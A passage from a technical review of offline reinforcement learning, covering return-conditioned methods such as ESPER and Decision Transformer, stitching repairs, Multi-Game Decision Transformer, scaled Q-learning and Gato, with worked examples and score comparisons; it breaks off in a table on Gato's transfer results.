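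ESPER replaces the return with a number that meets the condition. First, a network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. Its training rewards cluster labels that help predict the player's actions and penalises labels that help a second network predict the game's next state. A label that separated the lucky gamblers from the unlucky ones would help the second network predict who wins, so training would penalise it. The clusters therefore reflect how people played rather than how lucky they were. Next, ESPER estimates the average return of each cluster. Finally, it trains a Decision Transformer in the usual way, but with these averages in place of the actual returns.

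In the gambling game, the natural clusters are the three actions. Winning and losing gambles now share the label −2.5 and only the safe action is labeled 1, so a request for 1 produces the safe action. In 2048, changing the target moved the success rate between about 30% and 80%. ESPER predicts next states only during training, so the finished agent is still an action predictor.

The method needs a game whose next states a network can learn to predict. Its two opposing training goals make it sensitive to settings, and its clusters can differ from one training run to the next. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) describes a related fix, which conditions only on what the agent can control. It outperforms return conditioning in games with a lot of chance, but it still has trouble combining parts of different trajectories.

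### When the method is guaranteed to work

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a positive result as well. Consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Let f(s) be the return that the user requests in state s, and let J(π_f) be the average return that the model then earns. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every action has one fixed next state and reward, except with probability at most ε. The starting state can still be random.
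- From every starting state s₁, at least a share α of the recorded episodes earn exactly the requested return f(s₁).
- The request is consistent, meaning that it falls by each reward as it arrives, so that f(s) = f(s′) + r. Decision Transformer ensures this by subtraction.

The shortfall between the requested and the achieved return then has an upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)]-J(\pi_f)\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

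Without randomness, ε is 0 and the model earns exactly the return the user requests. If the best possible return occurs in the data and the user requests it, the model plays optimally. The theorem doesn't require expert data or a unique best action for each return, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists both as conditions.

The 1/α term weakens the guarantee when few recorded episodes earn the requested return. In 10-step episodes with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a surprise at each step, the shortfall is at most 0.12 points out of a possible 10 if a tenth of the recorded episodes earn that return. If only one in a thousand does, the limit rises to 10.02 points, more than the possible total, so the guarantee is worthless. When skilled play rarely earns a return in the records, many of the episodes that did earn it can be lucky ones, even if luck is rare overall.

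A small example from the same paper shows that the danger is real and not just the result of a loose bound. A good action earns 1 point 99% of the time, but the recorded players chose it in only 1% of episodes. A bad action earns 1 point 1% of the time, and they chose it in the other 99%. The two actions therefore account for equal numbers of successes, so a model asked for a return of 1 picks each half the time. It averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.99. Only returns of 0 and 1 occur, so no other request fixes the problem.

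### Exponentially many episodes, with no chance at all

The coverage assumption can fail badly even when the game is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a game that amounts to a choice between two corridors. Each correct move earns 1 point in the better corridor and half a point in the worse one, and a wrong move in either ends the scoring. The recorded players make the correct move 10% of the time in the better corridor and 50% of the time in the worse one.

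Suppose the user requests 3 points. Recorded players reached that total either with three correct moves in the better corridor, a chance of 1 in 1,000, or with six correct moves in the worse corridor, a chance of 1 in 64. The formula therefore favours the worse corridor, as it does for every total that corridor can produce, up to about H/2. The model favours the better corridor only if the user requests more than that, and such a return requires an unbroken run of more than H/2 correct moves, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The number of episodes needed to see one such run grows like 10^(H/2), which is ten billion for a 20-step game.

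Value learning needs far less data because it learns from single steps. The data must include the correct move in each state, which happens in a tenth of the visits to the better corridor, but no single player has to have made all the correct moves in a row.

The researchers found the same effect in a simulated task where a point moves around a plane. They recorded 100 random walks and gave a reward of 1 per step inside a goal region and −1 per step inside a ring around it. Walks that reached the goal tended to spend longer in the ring, so positive returns were very rare or absent. The return-conditioned networks never learned to earn a positive return. The networks did well when the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, though not as well as the value-learning method IQL.

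Narrow coverage can also favour return conditioning. On 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, Decision Transformer beat both of the value learners that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried. Every demonstration was fairly good, but together they covered too few states for reliable value estimates. On a related dataset of 5,000 expert episodes, the value learners' performance recovered.

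### Two trajectories that cross

Stitching fails for a similar reason. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) gives an example. Suppose the records contain two trajectories that pass through the same state X, one from A to a treasure worth 10 points and the other from B to a dead end worth nothing. An agent that starts at B should go to X and then turn towards the treasure. No recorded player took this route, but the records contain every step of it.

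Value learning finds it because the update for the step from B to X uses the estimated value of X, regardless of which trajectory that estimate came from. The first trajectory shows that X is worth 10 points, so the step from B is worth 10 as well.

A return-conditioned model has no such link between episodes. Every recorded return from B is 0, so a request for 10 there is outside the data. If the agent reaches X anyway, a network given only the current state and a request for 10 might still turn towards the treasure. Decision Transformer is also given the history, which helped it a lot in Pong but is a handicap here, because it shows that the agent came from B, and every recorded episode from B continued to the dead end.

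Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested stitching with their moving point and a wall. Some recorded trajectories left the start and moved upwards, and others began on the left and reached the goal. A plain return-conditioned network, which sees only the current state, did almost as well as the value learners, while Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added trajectories that left the start towards the right, the plain network failed too. In the easier version, it had followed the most common path until it reached states where conditioning on the requested return led it to the goal. One of the two value learners also did poorly in the harder version, so value learning makes stitching possible but doesn't guarantee it in practice.

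### Repairs for stitching

The most direct repair brings value learning back. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first train CQL on the records and then use its estimates to correct the return labels. They work backwards through each trajectory with the rule

$$R_{t-1}\leftarrow r_{t-1}+\max\big(R_t,\hat V(s_t)\big)$$

where V̂(s) is CQL's estimate of the value of state s. In the crossing example, the label at B rises from 0 to 10 because CQL values X at 10. CQL tends to underestimate, so when its estimate exceeds the recorded return, the player could probably have done better.

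On a 6-by-6 grid with only poor random episodes as data, Decision Transformer scored 15.9, CQL 40.0 and the relabelled version 42.2. On running robots, the relabelled version did worse than the ordinary Decision Transformer, averaging 45.5 against 52.5 across six datasets in a comparison by Wu and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues' own fix keeps the recorded returns but varies how much history the network receives. The best recorded return is 0 after the history "B, X" but 10 after "X" alone, so the program drops B and acts on the shorter history. To estimate the best return for each history length, the network trains with a loss that penalises underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates, which pushes the estimate towards the top of the observed range. It learns these estimates from the returns of complete episodes, without the step-by-step updates of value learning.

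The method averaged 63.4 on the six datasets, close to IQL's 66.7. About 90% of its gain over Decision Transformer came from two medium-replay datasets, which mix good and bad play and so offer the most opportunities to stitch together good parts of different trajectories.

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) set a new target at every step. Their method looks up or estimates the highest return that any recorded player went on to earn from the current state, and uses that as the target. In a game without chance, this is never worse than setting one target at the start and subtracting rewards from it. It may also explain why Chen and colleagues' shortest-path experiment succeeded, since their program also chose a new target at every node and joined pieces of different walks.

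One lookup is not enough for a route that requires several joins, because the highest recorded return from a state reflects only what a single player did from there. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the method with repeated relabelling. In each pass, they set the return-to-go at step h to

$$g_h\leftarrow r_h+\max\big(f^{\star}(s_{h+1}),\,g_{h+1}\big)$$

where f* is the highest label for that state after the previous pass. After H − 1 passes in a deterministic game, the resulting policy is as good as any that the records cover. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses only labels that already exist. But adding the reward to the best known value of the next state, and repeating until the information has travelled back to the start, is very close to what value learning does. The single lookup avoids value learning. The full guarantee, in substance,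 does not.

In their experiments on medium-sized AntMaze tasks, the single lookup raised Decision Transformer's score from 0 to at most 3.4. Adding a Q-learning component raised the score to about 50 on the one medium maze dataset where they tested it.

*QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does much better in these mazes without the step-by-step value updates of temporal-difference learning. The paper points out that when the only reward is for reaching a goal, the return-to-go labels every state in a successful episode as good and every state in a failed one as bad, so a state that occurs in both gets contradictory labels. QHyer replaces the return with a value estimate of how likely the recorded players were to reach the goal from a given state and action. It learns this estimate from where the trajectories went, pooling the evidence across episodes. At play time, the network predicts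 the highest such value available and chooses an action to match it.

On one medium AntMaze dataset, QHyer scored 92.2, compared with 71.2 for IQL, 0.8 for Decision Transformer and 0.0 for Wu and colleagues' adaptive-history method. The new input doesn't explain all of the improvement, because QHyer also changes the network. Decision Mamba, which keeps the return input but replaces the attention layers, scored 79.6 on the same data. The gap was wider on a larger maze, where QHyer scored 44.2 and Decision Mamba scored 23.2.

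None of these results solves the problem of luck, and some of the repairs probably make it worse. In a game of chance, the highest return recorded from a state is often the result of luck, so a method that always requests that return would gamble every time in the gambling game. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that games of chance remain an open problem for their approach, and the theory behind QHyer covers only deterministic games. In a 2026 review of this work, Wang and colleagues list the repairs for stitching and the repairs for chance separately.

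### Why Atari hid the problem

Paster and colleagues note that the standard tests of offline learning, including Atari and the simulated running robots, are deterministic or nearly so. If the same actions always lead to the same result, a high recorded return proves that those actions can earn it. ESPER therefore has nothing to correct in such tasks, and it performed much like Decision Transformer on the running robots.

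The Atari records in DQN-replay do contain some chance, because the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. That is far too often for Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound to guarantee anything, but it probably did little harm because a single repeat rarely decides the score. When a repeat makes the paddle in Breakout move late, the player corrects it, and over hundreds of steps the lucky and unlucky repeats roughly cancel out. A high final score therefore gives little information about whether the game repeated any particular action, so the condition in Paster and colleagues' theorem nearly holds.

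In Connect Four, one missed block can decide the game, and every win by stacking four pieces in a column includes a missed block. Offline-trained transformers have since shown in Pokémon battles that action predictors can still do well in games of chance, but in those games a high return is much weaker evidence of good play.

The Atari data also made stitching less important. DQN-replay covers each agent's whole training, so in many games it includes complete episodes worth imitating. AntMaze has few such episodes, which is consistent with Decision Transformer's low score there.

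## Multi-Game Decision Transformer: one model for 41 Atari games

Decision Transformer learned each Atari game separately, from 500,000 steps of play, and needed a target return from the user. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues at Google (2022) trained one network on 41 games, with 200 times as much data per game, and had the program choose a new target return at every step. Their largest model averaged 126% of the human reference score. A group working on value learning later got similar scores from the same records and much better scores from poor records, which cast doubt on the earlier impression that return conditioning gains the most from scale.

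### Turning 41 games into tokens

The data again come from DQN-replay. Lee and colleagues kept the 46 games in which DQN had clearly learned to beat random play, trained on 41 of them and held out five to test transfer. They used two recorded DQN runs, or 100 million steps, for each training game, for a total of 4.1 billion steps. They did not filter the data, so it includes weak play from early in DQN's training. Gato, the other well-known generalist agent of that year, learned only from near-expert play.

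Each step becomes 39 tokens: 36 for square patches of the 84-by-84-pixel grey screen, and one each for the return-to-go, the action and the reward. The whole dataset has almost 160 billion tokens. The context window holds only four steps, about a quarter of a second of play. The model can't follow a strategy that depends on an event from a second ago unless the screen still shows it, so its scores are a rough measure of how well an agent can play these games through quick reactions.

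The Multi-Game Decision Transformer converts every reward to −1, 0 or +1, which puts different games on a common scale. A target worth 10 points then counts as much as one worth 500, so the return-to-go reflects the number of scoring events more than the number of points. Whole numbers from −20 to 100 cover most of the returns in the data.

Decision Transformer orders each step as return, observation, action, while Multi-Game Decision Transformer uses observation, return, action, reward. Because the return now follows the observation, which is the game screen, the network can learn to predict roughly how much scoring is still to come from the current situation, and the user no longer has to supply the return. The network is trained to predict returns, actions and rewards but not screens, because predicting images would have required a larger network.

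### Expert action inference

A network that simply continues these records will often play badly, because many of the recorded games are bad. Lee and colleagues get better play by first picking a return that is high but still realistic, a procedure they call expert action inference. At every step, the network outputs a probability for each return R from −20 to 100, given the recent history h, which includes the current screen. The program then shifts these probabilities towards high returns:

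$$P(R\mid \text{expert},h)\;\propto\;P(R\mid h)\,\exp\!\Big(\kappa\,\frac{R+20}{120}\Big),\qquad \kappa=10$$

The agent draws a return from the new distribution and gives it to the network, which outputs a probability for each action. The agent then draws an action from those probabilities. Both draws exclude the least likely values, but the example below leaves out this step for simplicity.

The bounds in the formula come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the weight as exp(κR), which would multiply the weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for every extra point. The program would then nearly always request the highest return to which the network assigned any probability. With the appendix's bounds, the weight grows by a factor of 22,000 across the whole range of returns, or about 9% per point.

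Suppose the network expects one of three returns:

| Return still to come | Network's probability | Weight | Probability after the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3% | 12.2 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 50.0% | 148.4 | 19.5% |
| 70 | 16.7% | 1,808 | 79.4% |

The program will probably request 70, although the network gives it the lowest probability of the three. It will rarely request a return that the network rates as very unlikely. If the network gave a return of 100 a chance of 1 in 10,000, the tilt would raise that to only about 0.6%.

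The program weighs the possible returns from a situation before it considers any action, so it isn't comparing moves, although its preference for good returns can look like planning. Suppose half the recorded players in a situation made a careful move and always went on to score 40. The other half made a risky move, which led to 70 one time in three and to 10 otherwise. The careful move is better, averaging 40 against 30. Yet whenever the program draws 70 or 10, the network outputs the risky move, because only risky players got those returns. The program therefore takes the risk about 80% of the time.

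For a network that fits the records perfectly, the two draws together choose action a with probability

$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\beta(a\mid h)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\kappa\,\frac{R+20}{120}\Big)\,\Big|\,h,a\Big]$$

where β is again the share of recorded players who took the action. The average on the right is 148 for the careful move and 611 for the risky one, because a single very good outcome outweighs two bad ones. An agent that compared consequences would estimate 40 and 30 and make the careful move. Expert action inference is closer to deciding which recorded players to imitate. In Atari this rarely does much harm, since chance seldom decides the score, but the weakness that Paster and colleagues found in Decision Transformer remains.

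Lee and colleagues also tried sampling 128 returns and asking the model for the highest, which worked about as well. Those returns are also all predictions for a single situation, so they don't show what each move would lead to.

### How good is 126%?

The score is an interquartile mean, the average over the middle half of the games, which keeps extreme results from dominating. In Atlantis, the model scored 3.1 million points against about 29,000 for the human player, so a plain average over all the games would mostly reflect that one game.

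Even so, the number is sensitive to the choice of games. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, used the same scores for a comparison that left out one of the 41 games, Road Runner, in which the model does very well. Without it, the interquartile mean fell from 126% to 111.8%. The median over the remaining 40 games was 78.2%, and the model beat the human player in 19 of them. "Close to human level" fairly describes the average, but the model played some games very badly. It scored 5 points in Bank Heist, where the human player scored 753, and about an eighth of the human score in Seaquest.

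Lee and colleagues trained the largest model, with 200 million parameters, only once, which took eight days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. They tested it for 16 episodes per game. They trained a 40-million-parameter version five times, and it averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The larger model's 31-point lead is therefore unlikely to be due to random variation between training runs.

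The average score rose with each increase in model size, from 10 to 40 to 200 million parameters. This was the paper's most influential finding, because language models had improved with size in the same way and offline agents had not. Three sizes are too few to establish a precise scaling law, however, and the largest model did not do better in every game. In the scores that Kumar and colleagues list, it beat the 40-million-parameter model in 26 of 40 games, but in Amidar it scored 102 points to the smaller model's 1,704.

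Training on many games together may help larger networks. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, studied transformers that learn to predict what happens next in the game instead of the player's action. Larger networks made worse predictions in some games when each network learned only one, but more parameters helped in every game when one network learned 26 together.

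Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the return by removing it from the sequence, which turns the model into ordinary behaviour cloning. The full model did better in 31 of the 41 games. They also tried cloning only the best 10% of episodes, the comparison that has been hardest for Decision Transformer. With 40-million-parameter networks, this filtering improved cloning, but the return-conditioned model trained on all the episodes still did better. The return-conditioned model did worse when trained on only the best 10%.

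The Multi-Game Decision Transformer comparison is the best evidence that return conditioning on Atari does more than select good episodes, and it covers ten times as many games as Chen and colleagues' comparison. Training behavior cloning on only the best episodes hurt its performance in Chen and colleagues' experiment but helped in this one, probably because a tenth of 100 million steps is still plenty of data.

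Agents trained on a single game each still scored highest. Among the agents trained on many games, an online value learner came second, and CQL did poorly at every model size.

### Better than the games it learned from?

Lee and colleagues conclude that their best agents can outperform the data they learned from. The comparison of 126% with 101% supports this only in a weak sense, because 101% is an average over all the records, including beginners' games. A model that copied only the better players would also beat that average.

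"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" also reports a stricter test, which compares the model with the best score in each game's 100 million recorded steps. The model's three best episodes out of 16 improved greatly on that score in a number of games. This shows that the model can sometimes outscore all the recorded play in those games, but not that its usual play is better than the best recorded play.

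The model also played under easier conditions. To make the scores less variable, Lee and colleagues turned off the random repeats of the previous action that DQN had faced while producing the records. DQN would probably also have scored higher without the repeats, so this change, rather than learning, may account for some of the improvement.

### Five games outside the training set

Lee and colleagues held out Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner, chosen to represent different types such as mazes and shooting games. For each game, they continued training the model on 1% of its records, without selecting for good play. The paper's main text gives the size of this sample as 1 million steps, while the appendix gives roughly 500,000.

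In all five games, the fine-tuned model beat both CQL, which was also pretrained on the 41 games, and three methods that learn to represent the screen before imitating the new game's players. Larger versions of the model adapted better, but larger versions of CQL did not consistently do so. All the pretrained networks beat CQL trained on the new game alone. A comparison with the same transformer trained only on the new game would have been the most informative, because it would show how much of the score came from the other 41 games.

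Lee and colleagues left open whether their model could make a reasonable start at a new game without data from it, as a person who has played similar games usually can. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Read to Play (R2-Play)*, tried to make this possible by giving a Decision Transformer instructions for each game. The instructions paired a description written by ChatGPT with short clips of expert human play, labelled with the actions and the positions of important objects. They trained on 37 games and tested on 10 others, with no recorded play from those 10 in the training data. Instructions with both text and clips worked better than either alone. However, the combined scores are scaled to the best and worst methods in the comparison, so they rank the methods but don't show whether any of them played an unfamiliar game well.

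### The reply from value learning

Lee and colleagues attributed CQL's poor results to value learning, which they said became less stable in larger networks. Kumar, who had also led the work on CQL, and colleagues found that the poor results came largely from the choice of network. The earlier comparison had used Impala, a convolutional network for reading the screen, and both CQL and return conditioning had performed worse as Impala grew. With ResNets, a type of network common in image recognition, CQL improved steadily as the networks grew.

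Their version, scaled Q-learning, makes two other important changes. The network outputs probabilities for 51 possible values of the future return instead of a single estimate, and it rescales the vector it computes for each screen to a fixed length. In the largest network, predicting probabilities raised the median score from 59.5% to 98.9%. Removing CQL's pessimism lowered the interquartile mean from 114.1% to 13.5%.

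Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of records. The "near-optimal" set covers all of DQN's training, while the poor set covers only the first fifth, before DQN had become good at most games. The table gives interquartile means over 40 games.

| Records | The records themselves | Multi-Game Decision Transformer, 200M parameters | Scaled Q-learning, 80M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
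| Near-optimal | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |
| Poor | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |

On the near-optimal records, the methods score about the same. Each figure comes from one training run, so the 2.3-point gap is too small to show which is better. Scaled Q-learning used fewer than half the parameters.

On the poor records, scaled Q-learning clearly outperformed the return-conditioned model, winning in 28 of the 40 games and scoring 351 points to 39 in Breakout. This is what the theory of stitching predicts, because the poor records contain many good stretches but few complete games worth imitating. More surprisingly, the return-conditioned model scored well below the average of its own data. Scale had improved return conditioning where the records contained good play, but it did not make up for records that lacked it.

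Kumar and colleagues also repeated the transfer test on the five held-out games. Scaled Q-learning with pretraining beat the other methods by 82% on average, and it beat the same network trained only on the new game by 45%. The 45% gain is direct evidence that experience of other games helps. But pretraining did not help much when the network had to learn Space Invaders by playing it instead of from records.

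Later work supports the idea that value learning can scale. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tested whether predicting probabilities helps because it captures the spread of possible returns. Their most successful method ignores that spread. It divides the usual single target among neighbouring values, which turns the task into classification, and in multi-game Atari it still performed 1.8 to 2.1 times as well as predicting a number directly. They attribute the benefit mainly to better handling of noisy and shifting targets. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) classes Multi-Game Decision Transformer as essentially imitation learning, and reports that transformers trained with a form of value learning also improve predictably with size.

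One later comparison found the opposite. In *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024) retrained both systems on 15 games with a random 10% of the records. Multi-Game Decision Transformer scored 49.8% and scaled Q-learning 42.0%, while their own planning agent, JOWA, reached 78.9%. A random tenth still includes good play, which favours return conditioning. Cheng and colleagues also had to rebuild scaled Q-learning themselves and trained it for 1.75 million updates, whereas the original was trained for 10 million and was still improving. Their result is a reason not to treat scaled Q-learning as better in general, but it is weak evidence about records that contain no good play.

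### Setting the target from the data

The rule for choosing a return also lowered the model's scores. Lee and colleagues used the same tilt and the same upper bound of 100 in every game, although many games never produced a return near 100. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that the program could request returns of 60 to 100 in games whose records contain none that high. A small error in the network's forecast can cause this. If the network in the earlier example mistakenly gave a return of 100 a 1% chance, the tilt would raise that chance to 37%, and the network would have to choose an action for a request unlike anything in that game's records.

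Tatematsu and Wachi replace the fixed tilt with one calculated from each game's records. They count the last 10% of a DQN run's episodes as expert play. The weight of a return is then the share of episodes with that return that were expert:

$$P(\text{expert}\mid R)\;\propto\;\frac{\text{expert episodes with return } R}{\text{all episodes with return } R}$$

A return that never occurs in the expert episodes gets no weight. A second correction compares the network's forecasts over the first 20 steps with the returns in the records. The more they differ, the more the program relies on the records.

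Neither change requires retraining. Together they raised the released 200-million-parameter model's interquartile mean over 39 games from 135% to 173%. Scores improved by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four. Most of the gain in the mean came from the new weights, which alone raised it to 161%.

Some of the improvement may be due to a weak rerun of the original model. In Tatematsu and Wachi's tests on Krull, the unmodified model played at about human level and the corrected one at more than six times that level. But Lee and colleagues had already reported more than three times the human player's points with the unmodified model. The method also bases its weights on the returns of complete episodes, which can be too high as targets late in a game, when fewer points are left to win.

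Still, a better choice of target improved the same network's performance by more than a quarter, so part of the trained model's apparent limit came from the targets it was given. The fixed tilt may also have contributed to the 30.6% on poor records, where high returns are even rarer, but this is untested because Tatematsu and Wachi adjusted only the model trained on the full range of play.

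## Gato: one model for 604 tasks

In May 2022, DeepMind presented Gato, a single transformer trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, a box-pushing puzzle, simulated robots, a real robot arm, image captioning and chat (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, *A Generalist Agent*, 2022). It uses the same weights for every task. Unlike Multi-Game Decision Transformer, it takes no return as input and learned mostly from good play.

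Gato learned by plain behaviour cloning. Its novelty was the range of tasks, and the hope that training on some tasks would help with others. It did well on most of the tasks in its training data. There is much less evidence that its skills carried over to new tasks, and most of that evidence comes from tasks that resemble the ones it trained on.

### One stream of tokens

A transformer needs a single sequence, so Reed and colleagues converted every kind of data into tokens:

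- Text becomes pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Button presses and other discrete values become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous values, such as joint angles and torques, go into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.
- Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small image-processing network turns each patch into a vector.

Sensor readings can be large, so the program first squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1:

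$$F(x)=\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(100\,|x|+1)}{\log(25{,}601)}$$

This gives small values finer resolution. Readings of 1 and 2 are about 35 bins apart, while readings of 100 and 101 are half a bin apart. Torques and other continuous actions already lie between −1 and 1, so they skip this step. A torque of 0.5 goes into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

Each time step consists of the observation tokens, a separator and the action tokens, and an episode is a series of such steps. The network has 1.2 billion parameters and a context window of 1,024 tokens. The block-stacking robot has two cameras, each producing an image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 64 patches. One step therefore takes more than 128 tokens, so the window holds fewer than eight steps, or less than half a second of movement.

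Reed and colleagues limited Gato's size so that it could control a real robot without long delays. On the real arm, they still had to cut its context to a single step, so it acted on the current observation alone. Even then, it overran its 0.05-second time slot by about 0.01 seconds.

Training minimises

$$-\sum_{l} m_l\,\log p(s_l\mid s_1,\ldots,s_{l-1})$$

where s_l is the token at position l. The mask m_l is 1 if that token is text or a recorded action, and 0 if it is part of an image or another non-text observation. The network therefore uses the images as input, but training never asks it to predict them. Like Decision Transformer, the finished model therefore gives no forecast of the next screen.

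### Experts first, cloning second

Most of the control data came from specialist agents that had learned their tasks by reinforcement learning. For Atari, Reed and colleagues trained an agent called Muesli for 200 million steps in each game and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes during training. One of the few exceptions was BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions. Its data came from a scripted bot with access to information that the player does not have. Text and images made up about 15% of the training mix.

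The researchers then kept only episodes with at least 80% of the expert return, which they defined as the specialist's highest average return over a run of consecutive episodes. Each run was 1,000 episodes or a tenth of the data, whichever was smaller. If the expert return in a game was 500 points, they left out any episode below 400. The final Atari dataset has 63,400 episodes from 51 games. The researchers had recorded about 20,000 episodes per game, which suggests that the filter removed more than nine-tenths of them.

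Gato is a very large version of filtered cloning. The base model gets no return-to-go, so a user cannot prompt it for a higher score. Reed and colleagues did condition on the return in one fine-tuning experiment with the robot arm.

Gato did not learn by trial and error, but most of the agents whose records it was trained on did. To add a new game in the same way, someone would first have to train a good agent for it. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that no collection of control data compares in size with the text on the web, though they expect video and recordings of human play to help.

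### Prompting with a demonstration

Many of the 604 tasks have the same observation and action formats as other tasks, as with opening a drawer and closing a window in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. To help Gato tell such tasks apart without labels, a quarter of its training sequences begin with a prompt, a stretch of another episode in which the same specialist did the same task. Half of these prompts come from the end of the episode, where they often show the goal, and the rest come from random points.

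At play time, the program starts with the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration and adds the first observation. The network produces the action one token at a time, the program carries it out, and the new observation joins the sequence. The demonstration tokens fill the context window, so new steps soon push them out. The researchers found that it helped to give the network a memory of its earlier internal states during play, although they had trained it without one.

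### How a model can mislead itself

The prompt also reduces what *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls self-delusion. This error arises when a model trained to predict other players starts to act and treats its own actions as evidence about its task.

One example uses two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A network learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records, the opened box always contains the prize. When the network plays, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is one half. The prediction would be correct if the expert had chosen the box.

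In a longer game, the error affects later choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best, but plays it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the network, which does not know the best machine, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats this choice as the expert's, the probability that machine 3 is the best one becomes

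$$\frac{0.6\times 0.25}{0.6\times 0.25+4\times 0.1\times 0.75}=\frac{1}{3}$$

The probability began at 1 in 5, so losing has made machine 3 look better. The correct calculation leaves out the 0.6 and the 0.1, because the network's own choice contains no information about the machines. This gives 0.25/(0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%. In one simulated run, a model that made the error played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, though machine 1 was the best. Models that used the correct calculation were mostly playing machine 1 by the end of all three runs.

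A demonstration helps because its actions actually come from a player who knew the task. Three expert plays of machine 1 would raise the probability that it is the best to 98%, even before counting the payouts. After that, one mistaken choice by the network changes little. For Gato, a demonstration of the arm opening a drawer makes it less likely that a stray movement towards the window will switch the model to the wrong task.

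Ortega and colleagues argue that training on demonstrations alone can't eliminate the error in general, no matter how many there are or how good the network is. Their proposed remedy requires expert advice during play, as DAgger does, and Reed and colleagues left it for later work.

Ortega and colleagues point out that return conditioning involves the same error, because it treats the target return as evidence about the task when the user simply chose it. Language models also have this problem, because they continue from text they wrote themselves.

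Self-delusion matters less when the observation reveals the task, as when one Atari screen is enough to identify the game. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) tested a more ambiguous case in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, using JAT, their open replication of Gato. They trained one model on 10 Meta-World tasks without prompts, task labels or rewards, and it still reached 97.6% of the expert score. The starting positions of the objects were usually enough to show what to do. The estimated probability that adding the reward as an input improved the result was only 51.8%, with a margin of 2.5 points, so it may have made no difference.

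### Scores on the training tasks

Reed and colleagues scaled each score so that random play is 0% and the specialist that produced the training data is 100%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The 604 appear to include eight text and image datasets, which have no specialist score, so the share of control tasks above 50% is probably slightly higher.

The count gives a lot of weight to one domain. DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D worlds seen from the player's viewpoint, accounts for 254 of the tasks. In most of its levels the map hardly changes from one episode to the next, which makes it easier to succeed by repeating a familiar route. The average scores by domain vary much more:

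| Domain | Tasks | Gato's score (% of expert) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World | 45 | 87.0 |
| Sokoban | 1 | 68.0 |
| Procgen, games with generated levels | 16 | 60.8 |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9 |
| Simulated robots, from pixels | 28 | 26.3 |

On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 games and more than doubled the human score in 11 of them. Its average score was 30.9% because it was measured against the specialists, which were often far better than people. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on the 51 Atari games alone, and it beat the average human in 44. In the other seven, the specialists that supplied the data were also below human level.

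This comparison shows that cloning could reach human level in every game where the data contained play that good. Gato's lower count therefore came from learning everything else at the same time. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network would close the gap, and performance improved steadily with size in their tests of models with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion parameters. But Atari's 51 main games made up less than a tenth of Gato's training mix, so more training on them might also have helped.

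Gato's Sokoban result is the most relevant to planning. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Reed and colleagues write that planning ahead is necessary to succeed. Gato scored 68.0% without any explicit search, on a scale where random play is 0% and the expert's return is 100%. They do not report the share of puzzles solved.

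The score shows that an action predictor can do fairly well in a game designed to require foresight. The training data came from Muesli, which also plays without a deep search, so Gato may have copied good habits such as keeping boxes out of corners. It may also have learned to work out some consequences internally. Distinguishing these explanations would require examining the network's internals or testing it on puzzles where familiar habits fail, because one average score is consistent with both.

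### New tasks

In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish strong play in one game from transfer to another, and note that using one pretrained network for several purposes does not by itself demonstrate transfer. Gato's scores on its training tasks are therefore no evidence that learning BabyAI helped it play Atari.

To test transfer, Reed and colleagues held out four tasks from pretraining, then fine-tuned a 364-million-parameter version of Gato on 1 to 1,000 demonstrations of each. They compared a model with no pretraining to models pretrained on all the data, on data from the same domain only, or on text and images only.

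| Held-out task | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data best, then same domain; text and images no help |
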